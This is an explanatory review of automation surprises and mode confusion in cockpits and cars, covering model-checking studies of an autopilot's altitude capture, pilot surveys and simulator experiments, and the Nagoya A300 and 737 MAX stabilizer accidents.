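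The viewer has made a mode error, an action that suits one mode while the machine is in another. Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user changed it, so anyone who remembered all their key presses could work out the current mode.

Sarter and Woods argue that this no longer works when automation can change mode without a direct command from the supervisor, which is called an indirect mode change. An airliner's flight management system may change mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. A second pilot can also change the mode without the first pilot's agreement.

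After an indirect mode change, a pilot can make a mode error by doing nothing, because the aircraft keeps flying in the wrong mode. On a word processor, by contrast, being in the wrong mode does no harm until the user types something. Pilots don't watch the mode labels all the time. According to Sarter and Woods, they need to predict when a change will come so that they can look at the right label at the right moment.

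Pilots of a typical airliner have about 25 modes to keep track of, according to Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). The researchers found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the programmed flight plan.

Sarter and Woods cite the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, India, as an example of an indirect change. The aircraft was in OPEN DESCENT mode, in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. A pilot could select this mode by choosing a lower altitude and pulling a knob. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, choosing a lower altitude was enough, because the automation had already begun to level off. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise the aircraft was that close. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact,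 too late to recover with the engines at idle.

### The altitude capture, step by step

The captain in the NASA simulator study, who climbed through 5,000 feet and said "Oops, it didn't arm", met a similar trap. Palmer reported the case in 1995, and Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, retells it with the names of the modes. Four "pitch modes" matter here:

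| Pitch mode | What the autopilot does |
|---|---|
| VERT SPD | Climbs at the rate the pilot has set |
| IAS | Climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed the pilot has set |
| ALT CAP | Levels off smoothly at the target altitude, then changes to ALT HLD |
| ALT HLD | Holds the current altitude |

The pilot can also arm an altitude capture, which makes the aircraft stop climbing at a target altitude. Without it, an aircraft in VERT SPD or IAS keeps climbing past the target. If the capture is armed, the autopilot enters ALT CAP by itself as the aircraft nears the target. It disarms the capture at the same moment, since ALT CAP now handles the level-off.

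A pilot can manage most climbs with a simpler model, in which the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs and the capture determines whether the climb has a limit. The limit stays until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot removes it. Rushby and colleagues drew this model and the real autopilot as state machines, which are diagrams of a system's states and the events that move it between them. The table compares the relevant parts of the two.

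| Event | Pilot's model: climb limited | Real autopilot: capture armed | Real autopilot: ALT CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft gets near the target | Still limited | Changes to ALT CAP | Still ALT CAP |
| Pilot selects or adjusts VERT SPD or IAS | Still limited | Still armed | Climb has no limit |
| Aircraft reaches the target | Holds altitude | Holds altitude | Holds altitude |

The pilot's "climb limited" merges two real states, just as the woman's "closed" merged a locked and an unlocked garage door. The merger is harmless until the pilot adjusts the climb in ALT CAP. The captain did this about 900 feet below his target:

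| When | Event | Real autopilot | Captain's likely model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2,100 feet | Captain sets a target of 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute | VERT SPD, capture armed | Climb limited |
| Passing 4,000 feet | Captain presses the IAS button | IAS, capture armed | Climb limited |
| Three seconds later | Autopilot changes mode by itself | ALT CAP, capture disarmed | Climb limited |
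| A tenth of a second later | Captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute | VERT SPD, capture disarmed | Climb limited |
| At 5,000 feet | Aircraft keeps climbing | VERT SPD, capture disarmed | Aircraft should level off |

The automatic change mattered only because it altered the effect of the captain's next action, turning the wheel. If he had left the wheel alone, the aircraft would have levelled off at 5,000 feet, as he expected. Turning it a fifth of a second earlier would also have been safe.

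In *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a brief summary of the case, the pilot checks the mode display before he reaches for the wheel, and the autopilot changes mode while he is reaching. If this order is right, the display was correct when he looked, and he had no time to react to the change, because nobody can read a changed display and stop their hand in a tenth of a second. He could still have discovered the problem afterwards, but the only sign that the climb had no limit was a blank space where the display had shown "ALT".

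The effect of an unnoticed mode change can also build slowly. Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, quote a pilot whose aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute after its altitude capture disarmed. Neither pilot noticed until an air traffic controller asked for their altitude. They were at 28,500 feet and immediately started down to 24,000. If 24,000 feet was their assigned altitude, then at that rate of climb they had been above it for about 15 minutes.

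### Searching for a surprise

Researchers can look for mode changes that might mislead a supervisor before anyone flies the aircraft. They describe the real system and the supervisor's model of it as two state machines, give both the same events, and check after each event whether the two still match.

This is the test from the garage example. In the pilot's terms, the actual climb is "limited" if altitude capture is armed or the autopilot is in ALT CAP, and "not limited" otherwise.

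One can find the shortest surprise by starting with both machines in agreement and trying each event alone, then every two-event sequence, and so on. For example, the autopilot might begin in VERT SPD with the capture disarmed.

1. After one event, the machines always agree. Arming the capture makes the climb limited in both.
2. After two events, they still agree. If the pilot arms the capture and the aircraft gets near the target, the autopilot is in ALT CAP and the climb is limited in both.
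3. After three events, they can disagree. If the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft gets near the target and the pilot selects VERT SPD, the climb is limited only in the pilot's model.

A program called a model checker can do this for much larger systems. It tries every possible event from each combination of states it reaches, until it finds a disagreement or runs out of new combinations. Rushby used Murφ, a model checker from Stanford University, which found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds.

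A test pilot in a simulator behaves more like a real pilot than a state machine does, but can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby argues that searching all of a simplified model usually reveals more problems than testing part of the real system. His evidence comes from computer hardware and communication protocols, so the claim may not hold as well for cockpits.

The search can also test a repair. Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, looked for features of software that invite mistakes. According to Rushby, they examined this autopilot by hand, identified the indirect change to ALT CAP and proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft was actually holding its altitude. Rushby put their repair into his model and found another surprise. He then made further changes, with these results:

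| Version of the autopilot | A sequence that still causes a surprise |
|---|---|
| Original | Pilot arms the capture, aircraft gets near the target, pilot selects VERT SPD. The climb has no limit. |
| Capture stays armed until the autopilot enters ALT HLD | Pilot arms the capture and presses ALT HLD. This disarms the capture, but in the pilot's model it is still armed. |
| Pressing ALT HLD suspends the capture without disarming it | Pilot arms the capture, aircraft gets near the target, pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. The aircraft levels off anyway. |
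| The capture button does nothing during ALT CAP | None found |

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals for the autopilot, but they did not report the ALT HLD problem from their manual examination.

The last result assumes that the pilot knows the button does nothing in ALT CAP. When Rushby disabled the button in that mode, he also stopped the pilot's model from responding to it. A pilot who didn't know the button was disabled could press it, believe the capture was off and be surprised when the aircraft levelled off.

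### Does the display show enough?

Even a complete mental model is not enough if two states look the same to the supervisor but lead to different results. *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* therefore analyzes the user interface separately from the machine, the task and the user's model. An interface is inadequate if the same event, with the same display, can lead to outcomes that differ in a way that matters for the task.

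Andre and Degani describe how a cruise control misled Degani on a highway one rainy night. He had set it to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten the cruise control was on. He took his foot off the accelerator, expecting the car to keep slowing down on the ramp. When its speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over, and the car surged into an empty intersection.

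While the driver had his foot on the accelerator, the cruise control could have been in either of two states. If it was switched on without a set speed, the car would keep slowing down when he lifted his foot. If it was engaged but overridden by the accelerator, it would resume at 40. The switches looked the same in both cases, and the car had no indicator to tell them apart. As Andre and Degani point out, even a driver who understood the system perfectly couldn't have predicted from the controls which would happen.

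The test deliberately assumes that the driver doesn't remember what he did earlier. This is a strict standard, since a driver who remembered setting the speed would have known what to expect. But a driver can forget the setting during ten miles of driving by hand, and this change was the only one the system made by itself.

The autopilot's display distinguished the states the captain confused. Its label changed from IAS to ALT CAP, and "ALT" disappeared from the window that shows what is armed. A pilot who knew the rules and read the display at the right moment could have predicted the effect of turning the wheel. Unlike the cruise control, which needs a better display, the autopilot needs simpler rules, or a pilot who knows the existing ones and has time to use them.

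Rushby also tested whether a display would help a forgetful pilot. He let the pilot's mental model switch to the wrong state at any time and added a light that showed whether the capture was armed. If the pilot checked the light before every action, the repaired autopilot produced no surprises after those actions. But in Rushby's model, the pilot checks the light and acts in one step, so nothing can change in between. In the simulator, the mode changed just before the captain turned the wheel.

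### Limits of the method

The search depends on the two descriptions researchers give it. Rushby did not know whether his version matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, since he only wanted to demonstrate the method. State machines do suit autopilots well. Degani and Heymann (2000) report in *Pilot autopilot interaction* that more than 80% of the code in modern automatic flight control systems consists of logical statements, and the rest is continuous equations.

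The pilot's mental model is harder to get right. Rushby and colleagues suggest building a general model from training manuals, because results based on a single pilot's model would apply only to that pilot. But Mauro and colleagues found that pilots understood some automation surprises much better than others, so a model based on the manuals may fit most pilots for one part of the autopilot and few for another.

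A search also can't show how often a surprise will happen, because it treats a sequence that pilots perform on every flight the same as one they might perform once in a career. Some sequences may even be impossible. In Rushby's model, for example, the aircraft can reach its target altitude before it gets near that altitude. He left such sequences in deliberately, because a design with no surprises in this looser model has none in a stricter one either. But someone then has to check whether each surprise the search finds could really occur.

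Larger systems take much more work to check, because even 25 independent on/off settings have about 34 million possible combinations. Rushby's examples had between 7 and 14 reachable states. He wrote that model checkers routinely handled tens of millions, and often far more with methods that treat many states at once. Quantities such as altitude or speed add combinations even faster, so Rushby recorded only whether the aircraft was near its target. Researchers who simplify a system this way must decide which details to omit, and they can leave out an important one just as a pilot can.

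In a later review, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013) write that formal verification can prove whether an "appropriately scaled" model of a system has desirable properties. The proof applies to the real system only as far as the model matches it. A literature survey in *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* reports that formal verification has been particularly successful in computer hardware. Researchers have also used it to study interfaces, mostly by checking the properties of a formal model.

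Other researchers have tried to include more of the real situation. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) studies a programmable device using separate models of the person's goals and tasks, the interface, the automation and the surroundings. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulation to look for automation surprises early in design. A simulation can include the timing and motion that Rushby left out, and a model checker can cover sequences nobody thought to simulate.

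## How often are trained supervisors surprised, and why?

A model checker can show that a surprise is possible, but not how often trained people experience it or what they misunderstood. To find out, researchers have questioned pilots, read their incident reports, and watched pilots and drivers in simulators and on test tracks.

### How often pilots are surprised

Cockpit automation surprises an airline pilot about three times a year on average, according to de Boer and Hurts's survey of 200 Dutch pilots in *Automation surprise*. The typical respondent made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. De Boer and Dekker analysed part of the same survey.

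About 90% of these surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one led to damage. De Boer and Dekker expect each pilot to have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years.

The survey also counted mild surprises. It asked pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" One pilot described an aircraft that could turn back towards the start of an approach after the crew programmed a new approach. The pilot knew why this happened and was surprised for only a fraction of a second. Landman (2017) distinguishes surprise, a mismatch between new information and what a person expected, from startle, a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening, so a slow, harmless event can surprise a pilot without startling them.

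The estimate could be too high or too low. Pilots chose whether to take part, and those with a recent surprise may have been more willing to reply. But pilots can't report surprises they have forgotten, or misunderstandings that ended before they noticed them.

Incident reports give more detail about the serious cases. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched a year of airline crews' reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database, and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the crew. Researchers can't calculate a rate from these reports because nobody knows how many surprises went unreported. Of the reported surprises, 55% came during arrival and approach, and only 13% in cruise. In 149 cases, the aircraft's speed or flight path had changed substantially before the crew noticed.

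Trippe and Mauro identified a trigger in 213 cases. In 140 of these, the pilots had operated the automation incorrectly, often while following an instruction from air traffic control. The automation then carried out a command they did not realize they had given.

The incident reports also differ from the Dutch survey on who noticed the problem. Air traffic controllers discovered none of the surprises in the survey, but in the incident reports they noticed 20% of the problems before or at the same time as the pilots, and they were first to notice 63% of the course deviations. Pilots may be more likely to file a report when a controller has caught them off course. Even so, the difference suggests that a survey of remembered surprises can miss problems that someone outside the cockpit had to point out.

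### What pilots had not learned, or did not use

To learn what the surprises were about, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. The largest group of problems concerned vertical navigation, in which the flight management system calculates a path for the climb or descent and flies it. Many pilots said they couldn't picture the path it had calculated.

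One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did so without changing the cruise altitude they had entered in the computer, and they overlooked its effect on the descent. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots worked out why, they had passed the descent point. The automation then flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

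Another common surprise involved speed. A pilot who lowered the cruising speed might expect the descent speed to drop too, but the computer stored the descent speed on a separate page. If nobody changed it there, the aircraft sped up when it began to descend.

Sarter and Woods followed the survey with an experiment in which 20 pilots flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience in highly automated aircraft, and six were finishing their training for the 737-300. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each pilot did. The pilots also answered questions about what the automation would do, mostly during quiet parts of the flight.

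Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder. Seven pilots, for instance, did not know how to leave the automatic approach mode once it was guiding the aircraft to the runway. If air traffic control ordered a turn to avoid a collision at that point, these pilots would have no time to experiment.

The most informative question came just before takeoff, when each pilot explained how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle is still setting takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the thrust levers back without disconnecting it, the levers move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. The researchers then asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle:

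| Pilots | What they knew about the autothrottle |
|---|---|
| 13 | Did not understand how it controls the engines during takeoff |
| 3 | Realised, when asked, that they had missed a step |
| 4 | Included the step from the start, although one could not say why it was needed |

The follow-up question separated pilots who had never learned about a force from pilots who knew about it but had not thought of it. The separation isn't perfect, because the question was also a hint, so some of the three may have worked out the answer on the spot. But Sarter and Woods had seen the same pattern when they observed ten crews in training. A pilot could describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff and still struggle to apply that knowledge to an abandoned one. Education researchers call this "inert knowledge".

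### Why experience does not close the gaps

More experience with the aircraft helped in some ways. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target for it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed clearly on only three of the flight's tasks.

Mauro and colleagues found even less benefit from experience. The captains had flown about 10,900 hours on average and the first officers about 2,400, yet neither rank nor flight hours predicted how well a pilot explained the five surprises. The kind of surprise made a large difference. The highest share of pilots, 83%, correctly explained a case in which the autopilot flew through the radio beam that marks the line of the runway because air traffic control had ordered a sharp turn. The lowest share, 21%, correctly explained a case in which the aircraft missed the altitude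 limits on a programmed descent. (The 19% and 86% in the paper's abstract are numbers of pilots, not percentages.) A pilot flying by hand can overshoot a beam for the same reasons as the autopilot, whereas the descent depends on calculations the pilot never sees.

Sarter and Woods suggest that gaps in pilots' knowledge last partly because pilots can get by without filling them. The flight management system offered at least five ways to change altitude, and pilots tended to learn a few well and keep to them. Situations that would expose a gap are rare, and pilots can often avoid them by switching to a simpler mode. Some pilots discovered their gaps only in the simulator, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Surveys of how well pilots think they understand their automation will therefore tend to underestimate the problem.

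All the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment flew the Boeing 737-300, an early automated airliner. Sarter and Woods later collected reports of surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority, to find out whether they had similar difficulties. The Dutch survey also suggests that the problem is not limited to the 737-300, because its respondents flew a range of types, including the Airbus A330 and the Boeing 777.

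### Looking without noticing

Some of the failures in the simulator had little to do with missing knowledge. Near the end of the flight, Sarter and Woods cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its symbols vanished from the display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the researchers did not time them exactly. These pilots knew what a glideslope is, but they kept relying on it after it had stopped. The display also gave them a poor cue, since people can easily miss the disappearance of a symbol.

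Eye-tracking can show whether a pilot looked at a display. In an experiment described in *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour simulated trip while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The experimenters artificially changed a mode label at three points to see whether the pilots noticed. After the flight, the pilots took a test of their mental models.

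Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at the indications of what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was on, and they missed automatic mode changes. At other times they looked at a mode label but didn't work out what it meant for the aircraft. The researchers attributed these failures partly to displays that were hard to interpret and partly to gaps in the pilots' understanding.

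Eye movements are an imperfect measure of awareness. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that people can look at an indication without understanding it, and can be aware of information they have not looked at. For example, a pilot might hear the engines change.

A failure to look can come from a gap in knowledge, because, as Mumaw notes, what pilots monitor depends on what they know about the system. A pilot who doesn't know that the autopilot can change mode near the target altitude has no particular reason to check the mode label then. This looks like poor monitoring on an eye-tracking record, but a pilot told to monitor more carefully still wouldn't know when to look.

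### Drivers who crashed while watching

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car whose automation drove very reliably behind another vehicle for 30 minutes. That vehicle then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The drivers had to recognise that they needed to intervene.

Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Despite these measures, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

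These drivers were watching the road and still did not act in time, so looking away can't explain the crashes. The researchers concluded that supervising a car requires understanding that action is needed, as well as watching the road. The drivers probably expected the car to deal with the object, as it had dealt with everything else for half an hour.

The result doesn't rule out other kinds of inattention, because a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, and eye position doesn't reveal this. Drivers may also have trusted the system too much, accepting that it had limits but still thinking it would manage this particular obstacle. Most drivers avoided such a crash, so a false expectation does not always override what a person can see.

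In 2013, Beggiato and Krems gave drivers a correct, incomplete or incorrect description of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, and followed how their mental models changed with use. The models became more accurate, but limitations that drivers had read about and never encountered tended to fade from them. This may help explain why a warning before a drive can have little effect after a long period without trouble.

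### Is the supervisor at fault, or the whole system?

Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on the individual. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to the individual, so their remedy is to make people more resistant to it. Someone who blames a surprise on a pilot's faulty mental model may likewise look to that pilot's training for a remedy.

Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) treat surprise as a normal part of making sense of a complicated situation. People fit what they see into their current understanding and may overlook clues that don't fit. They are surprised when the mismatch becomes too large to overlook, and they then have to build a new understanding. Like Sarter and Woods's idea of a joint cognitive system, this account treats thinking in a cockpit as distributed across people and equipment, so it leads researchers to ask why the crew, displays and procedures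 together failed to keep the pilots informed.

The data-entry problems in Sarter and Woods's survey fit the distributed view well. Pilots reported 54 of them, often under time pressure, and some contributed to altitude violations. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software, so a way of entering an altitude limit that worked in one aircraft might fail in the next. The computer then displayed "Invalid Entry" without showing the right format. Better training would help individual pilots, but using one version across the fleet would remove the cause.

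A second pilot can also fail to provide an independent check. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, recorded the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews in a simulator. The monitoring pilot's gaze tended to follow the same pattern as the other pilot's instead of complementing it. Two conscientious pilots can therefore miss the same thing, which may be one reason so few pilots in the Dutch survey learned of a surprise from a colleague.

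De Boer and Dekker used the survey to compare the two accounts. They drew three predictions from each:

| Question | Complacency account | Sensemaking account | What pilots reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust fall after the surprise? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% a drop in the upper half of the scale |
| Who noticed the surprise? | An alarm or another pilot | The pilot | 89% noticed it themselves |
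| What caused it? | Too much trust, or poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | System malfunction 63%, wrong input 24%, too much trust 21%, lack of knowledge 19%, poor awareness 14% |

They concluded that all three results supported the sensemaking account, but the evidence on causes is weaker than their paper suggests. The paper reports excessive trust at 12% and poor awareness at 8%, both well below lack of knowledge at 19%. Those first two figures are shares of the 315 causes pilots named, and pilots could name several causes per surprise. The 63% for system malfunction must be a share of the 180 surprises. As shares of surprises, excessive trust rises to 21% and poor awareness to 14%, as shown in the table. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

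The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what pilots meant by "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker think most of them meant that the automation had done something they didn't think it should do. Certified aircraft systems are very reliable, so misunderstandings are probably more common than real faults. This is plausible, but the survey did not establish what happened in each case. In Trippe and Mauro's incident reports, the automation or another technical system seemed to have triggered about a quarter of the surprises. Those reports rarely included what maintenance staff found, so they can't show how often the systems had actually failed.

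When de Boer and Dekker asked how often each cause contributes to surprises in general, respondents rated lack of knowledge slightly higher than excessive trust or poor awareness. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very often), wrong input averaged 3.4, lack of knowledge 3.1, excessive trust 2.9 and poor awareness 2.6.

The other two comparisons don't clearly favour one account over the other. A complacent pilot may also be the first to notice when the aircraft does something obviously wrong, so the 89% figure fits both accounts. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that researchers have found no strong link between how much people say they trust automation and how little they monitor it, so reported trust is a poor guide to behaviour. They also consider whether pilots more readily remember the surprises they caught themselves, or take credit for the discovery to protect their self-esteem. They call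 this explanation "slightly far-fetched", but their data can't exclude it.

Even if the survey is evidence against complacency as a cause, it is weak evidence that the causes are distributed, because it recorded what individual pilots thought and did not examine their displays or procedures. Weak feedback and incorrect mental models can also reinforce each other. Sarter and Woods point out that weak feedback makes it harder for pilots to correct their mental models through experience, and an incorrect model in turn makes the displays harder to interpret.

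### The hindsight objection

De Boer and Dekker also object to terms such as "complacency" and "lack of situational awareness", which they say explain nothing and "ultimately only blame the operator". They place themselves in a school of safety research that treats human error as a symptom of problems in the wider system.

A critic could argue that calling a supervisor's mental model incomplete doesn't explain a surprise, because every mental model is incomplete. After any surprise, an investigator who knows what happened can find something the supervisor left out and name it as the cause.

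This criticism is weaker when researchers identify the gap beforehand. Sarter and Woods asked pilots how they would abandon a takeoff before the simulated aircraft had moved, and found 13 who would not have expected the thrust levers to advance again. Beggiato and Krems went further by creating the gaps themselves through the descriptions they gave drivers. Mauro and colleagues tested pilots' understanding separately from any real incident, but they told the pilots what the automation had done and asked why, which is easier than predicting what it will do. In the eye-tracking experiment, pilots took the mental-model test after the flight, and the flight itself could have changed what they knew.

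Even finding a gap in pilots' knowledge beforehand does not prove that the gap causes surprises in service. Neither Sarter and Woods nor Mauro and colleagues followed their pilots to see whether those with a particular gap were later surprised in the matching way. The objection also applies to de Boer and Dekker's reading of "system malfunction", since they inferred faulty mental models from what pilots wrote after the event. They accept that researchers would need to examine individual surprises to confirm it. In a stronger test, researchers would first measure what pilots know, then predict which events should surprise each of them, and then record which ones do.

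## What happened in accidents where several controllers acted at once?

Serious accidents often involve several people and devices acting on the same aircraft or car, each of which may have incomplete information about what the others are doing.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, set out a framework for such cases in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She asks which limits the system had to stay within, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft, and why its controllers failed to enforce them. Investigators have traditionally described an accident as a chain of events that starts with an error or a broken part.

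To enforce a limit, a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process, and a model of it. The model has to cover the current state, how the parts affect each other and how the state can change. A thermostat's model may include only a temperature and a target, while a pilot's has to cover the aircraft, its automation and the other pilot. An accident can happen when a controller's model stops matching the process, even if every part works as designed.

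Having several controllers creates two further problems. Controllers can act on the same thing without knowing it if their responsibilities overlap. And when a task isn't clearly assigned to any of them, each can assume that another has done it, so it doesn't get done.

Leveson also counts manufacturers, airlines and regulators as controllers, because they decide how equipment behaves and what crews learn about it. Their models can also have gaps. An autopilot's designer, for example, has to predict how pilots will use it.

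### Nagoya, 1994

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying the approach to Nagoya by hand. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the flight from the aircraft's recorders.

The stabilizer and elevators at the tail of an A300 raise or lower its nose. The stabilizer is a small wing that pivots as a whole and sets the aircraft's balance, or trim. The elevators are hinged panels along the stabilizer's rear edge, and pilots move them by pushing or pulling the control column. The whole stabilizer has about three times the area of the elevators, so moving it one degree has much more effect than moving the elevators one degree.

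At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing. The lever is just below the thrust lever's knob, and pilots move it in the same direction as they move the thrust lever to reduce thrust. Triggering it increased thrust and put the aircraft's guidance system into GO AROUND mode. The captain noticed within seconds and told the first officer to "disengage it", but they continued the approach.

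| Local time | Event | Stabilizer angle |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:05 | First officer triggers the go-around lever | 5.3° nose-up |
| 20:14:18 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which go into GO AROUND mode | 5.3° nose-up |
| About 20:14:36 | Stabilizer gets close to its limit | 12.3° nose-up |
| 20:14:49 | First officer disconnects the autopilots | 12.3° nose-up |
| 20:14:57 | An automatic function adds thrust to prevent a stall | 12.3° nose-up |
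| 20:15:03 | Captain takes over | 12.3° nose-up |
| 20:15:11 | Captain gives up the landing and adds thrust | 12.3° nose-up |

For half a minute at Nagoya, the first officer pushed the column forward to get back down to the approach path, while the autopilots moved the stabilizer to make the aircraft climb. At first, his push cancelled the stabilizer's effect. He also reduced thrust, which lowers the nose of an aircraft with engines under its wings. The aircraft flew level and then descended, roughly as he wanted. His compensation for the autopilots hid a growing imbalance, as the autopilot's own compensation had on Flight 006.

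Disconnecting the autopilots did not solve the problem, because the stabilizer stayed where they had left it. Two seconds later, the first officer told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.

The aircraft was slowing and its nose was rising when a third automatic function, called alpha floor, increased thrust to prevent a stall. The extra thrust would help a balanced aircraft, but here it raised the nose further. The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and reduced thrust, but the nose kept rising. When he gave up the landing and added thrust, the aircraft climbed steeply until its nose was more than 50 degrees up. It stalled and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

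### Why pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot

In most modes, the A300's autopilot disconnected if a pilot pushed or pulled the column with more than 15 kilograms of force, but it didn't in GO AROUND mode, or in LAND mode close to the ground. In those cases, a pilot could overpower the autopilot's control of the elevators but not of the stabilizer. According to the FAA, the aircraft's manual described this override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot.

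The override therefore left the autopilot and the first officer both controlling the aircraft's pitch, with opposite goals. The autopilot was supposed to make the aircraft climb. The aircraft was not climbing enough, so the autopilot kept moving the stabilizer, and the first officer had to push harder. He also used the switch that normally adjusts the stabilizer, but it has no effect while the autopilot is engaged.

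According to the FAA, the designers had assumed that crews would not push against an engaged autopilot for long. In March 1985, an A300 crew did so while the autopilot was set to hold an altitude. The stabilizer moved fully nose-up, and the nose rose to 24 degrees before the crew recovered. Airbus then introduced the 15-kilogram disconnect but did not extend it to GO AROUND mode. Two similar incidents followed in that mode, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991.

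In June 1993, Airbus told airlines about a modification that would make the autopilot disconnect in GO AROUND mode too, if the aircraft was above 400 feet. The aircraft that crashed at Nagoya had the earlier change but not this one. Airbus had classed the modification as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory", so China Airlines decided to install it when each flight control computer next needed repair. None went for repair in the ten months before the accident.

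The Commission concluded that the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the imbalance. It criticised Airbus for not explaining the earlier incidents well enough for airlines to see why the modification mattered, and said the French authorities should have made airlines install it promptly. It also warned that a pilot could still cause the same conflict on a modified aircraft by pushing against the autopilot below 400 feet.

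### What the Nagoya crew left out

The pilots knew they were in GO AROUND mode, at least at first. The captain mentioned it at 20:14:30 and again 15 seconds later. They probably pressed the LAND button to try to leave it, but the button could not cancel GO AROUND mode directly. They first had to select other modes for both the aircraft's direction and its climb or descent.

They seem not to have known that the stabilizer was moving. The Commission offers three possible reasons why the captain kept telling the first officer to push:

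- He did not realise that the autopilots were engaged.
- He knew they were engaged but believed that the first officer had cancelled GO AROUND mode.
- He thought a pilot could safely overpower the autopilots, as his experience on the Boeing 747 may have suggested.

In the first two cases, he would have thought a force he knew about was inactive. In the third, he would have known the autopilots were acting but not that they still controlled the stabilizer.

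It is even less clear whether the first officer knew about the danger. During his simulator training in 1992, his instructor checked off a demonstration of autopilot misuse during a go-around, but the Commission could not establish what the demonstration had involved. If it covered the stabilizer, he may have known about the danger and failed to think of it under pressure. The manual also warned pilots about pushing against the autopilot, but the Commission found its advice confusing because it presented the override both as a protection and as something to avoid.

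The stabilizer's movement was hard to notice. Two indicators and two turning wheels showed it, but they were on the panel between the pilots, where someone looking at the runway would not see them, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had designed a sound to warn pilots whenever the stabilizer moved. After British regulators asked for less of this noise during automatic landings, Airbus turned it off whenever the autopilot was flying, so the Nagoya crew did not get a warning that might have helped them.

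Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists twelve causes. Six are at least partly about the aircraft's design, its manual or the missing modification. The others include the captain's late takeover and poor coordination between the pilots. The FAA, however, describes the investigation as focusing mainly on crew error.

### The two 737 MAX accidents

The stabilizer was also central to two accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX, but there an automatic function moved it nose-down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes this function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was high. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this.

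MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. (Flaps are wing panels that pilots extend for takeoff and landing.) If the measured angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down. A false reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

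Two cutout switches could stop MCAS completely by disconnecting the electric motor that moved the stabilizer. This also disabled the pilots' own trim switches, so the pilots had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

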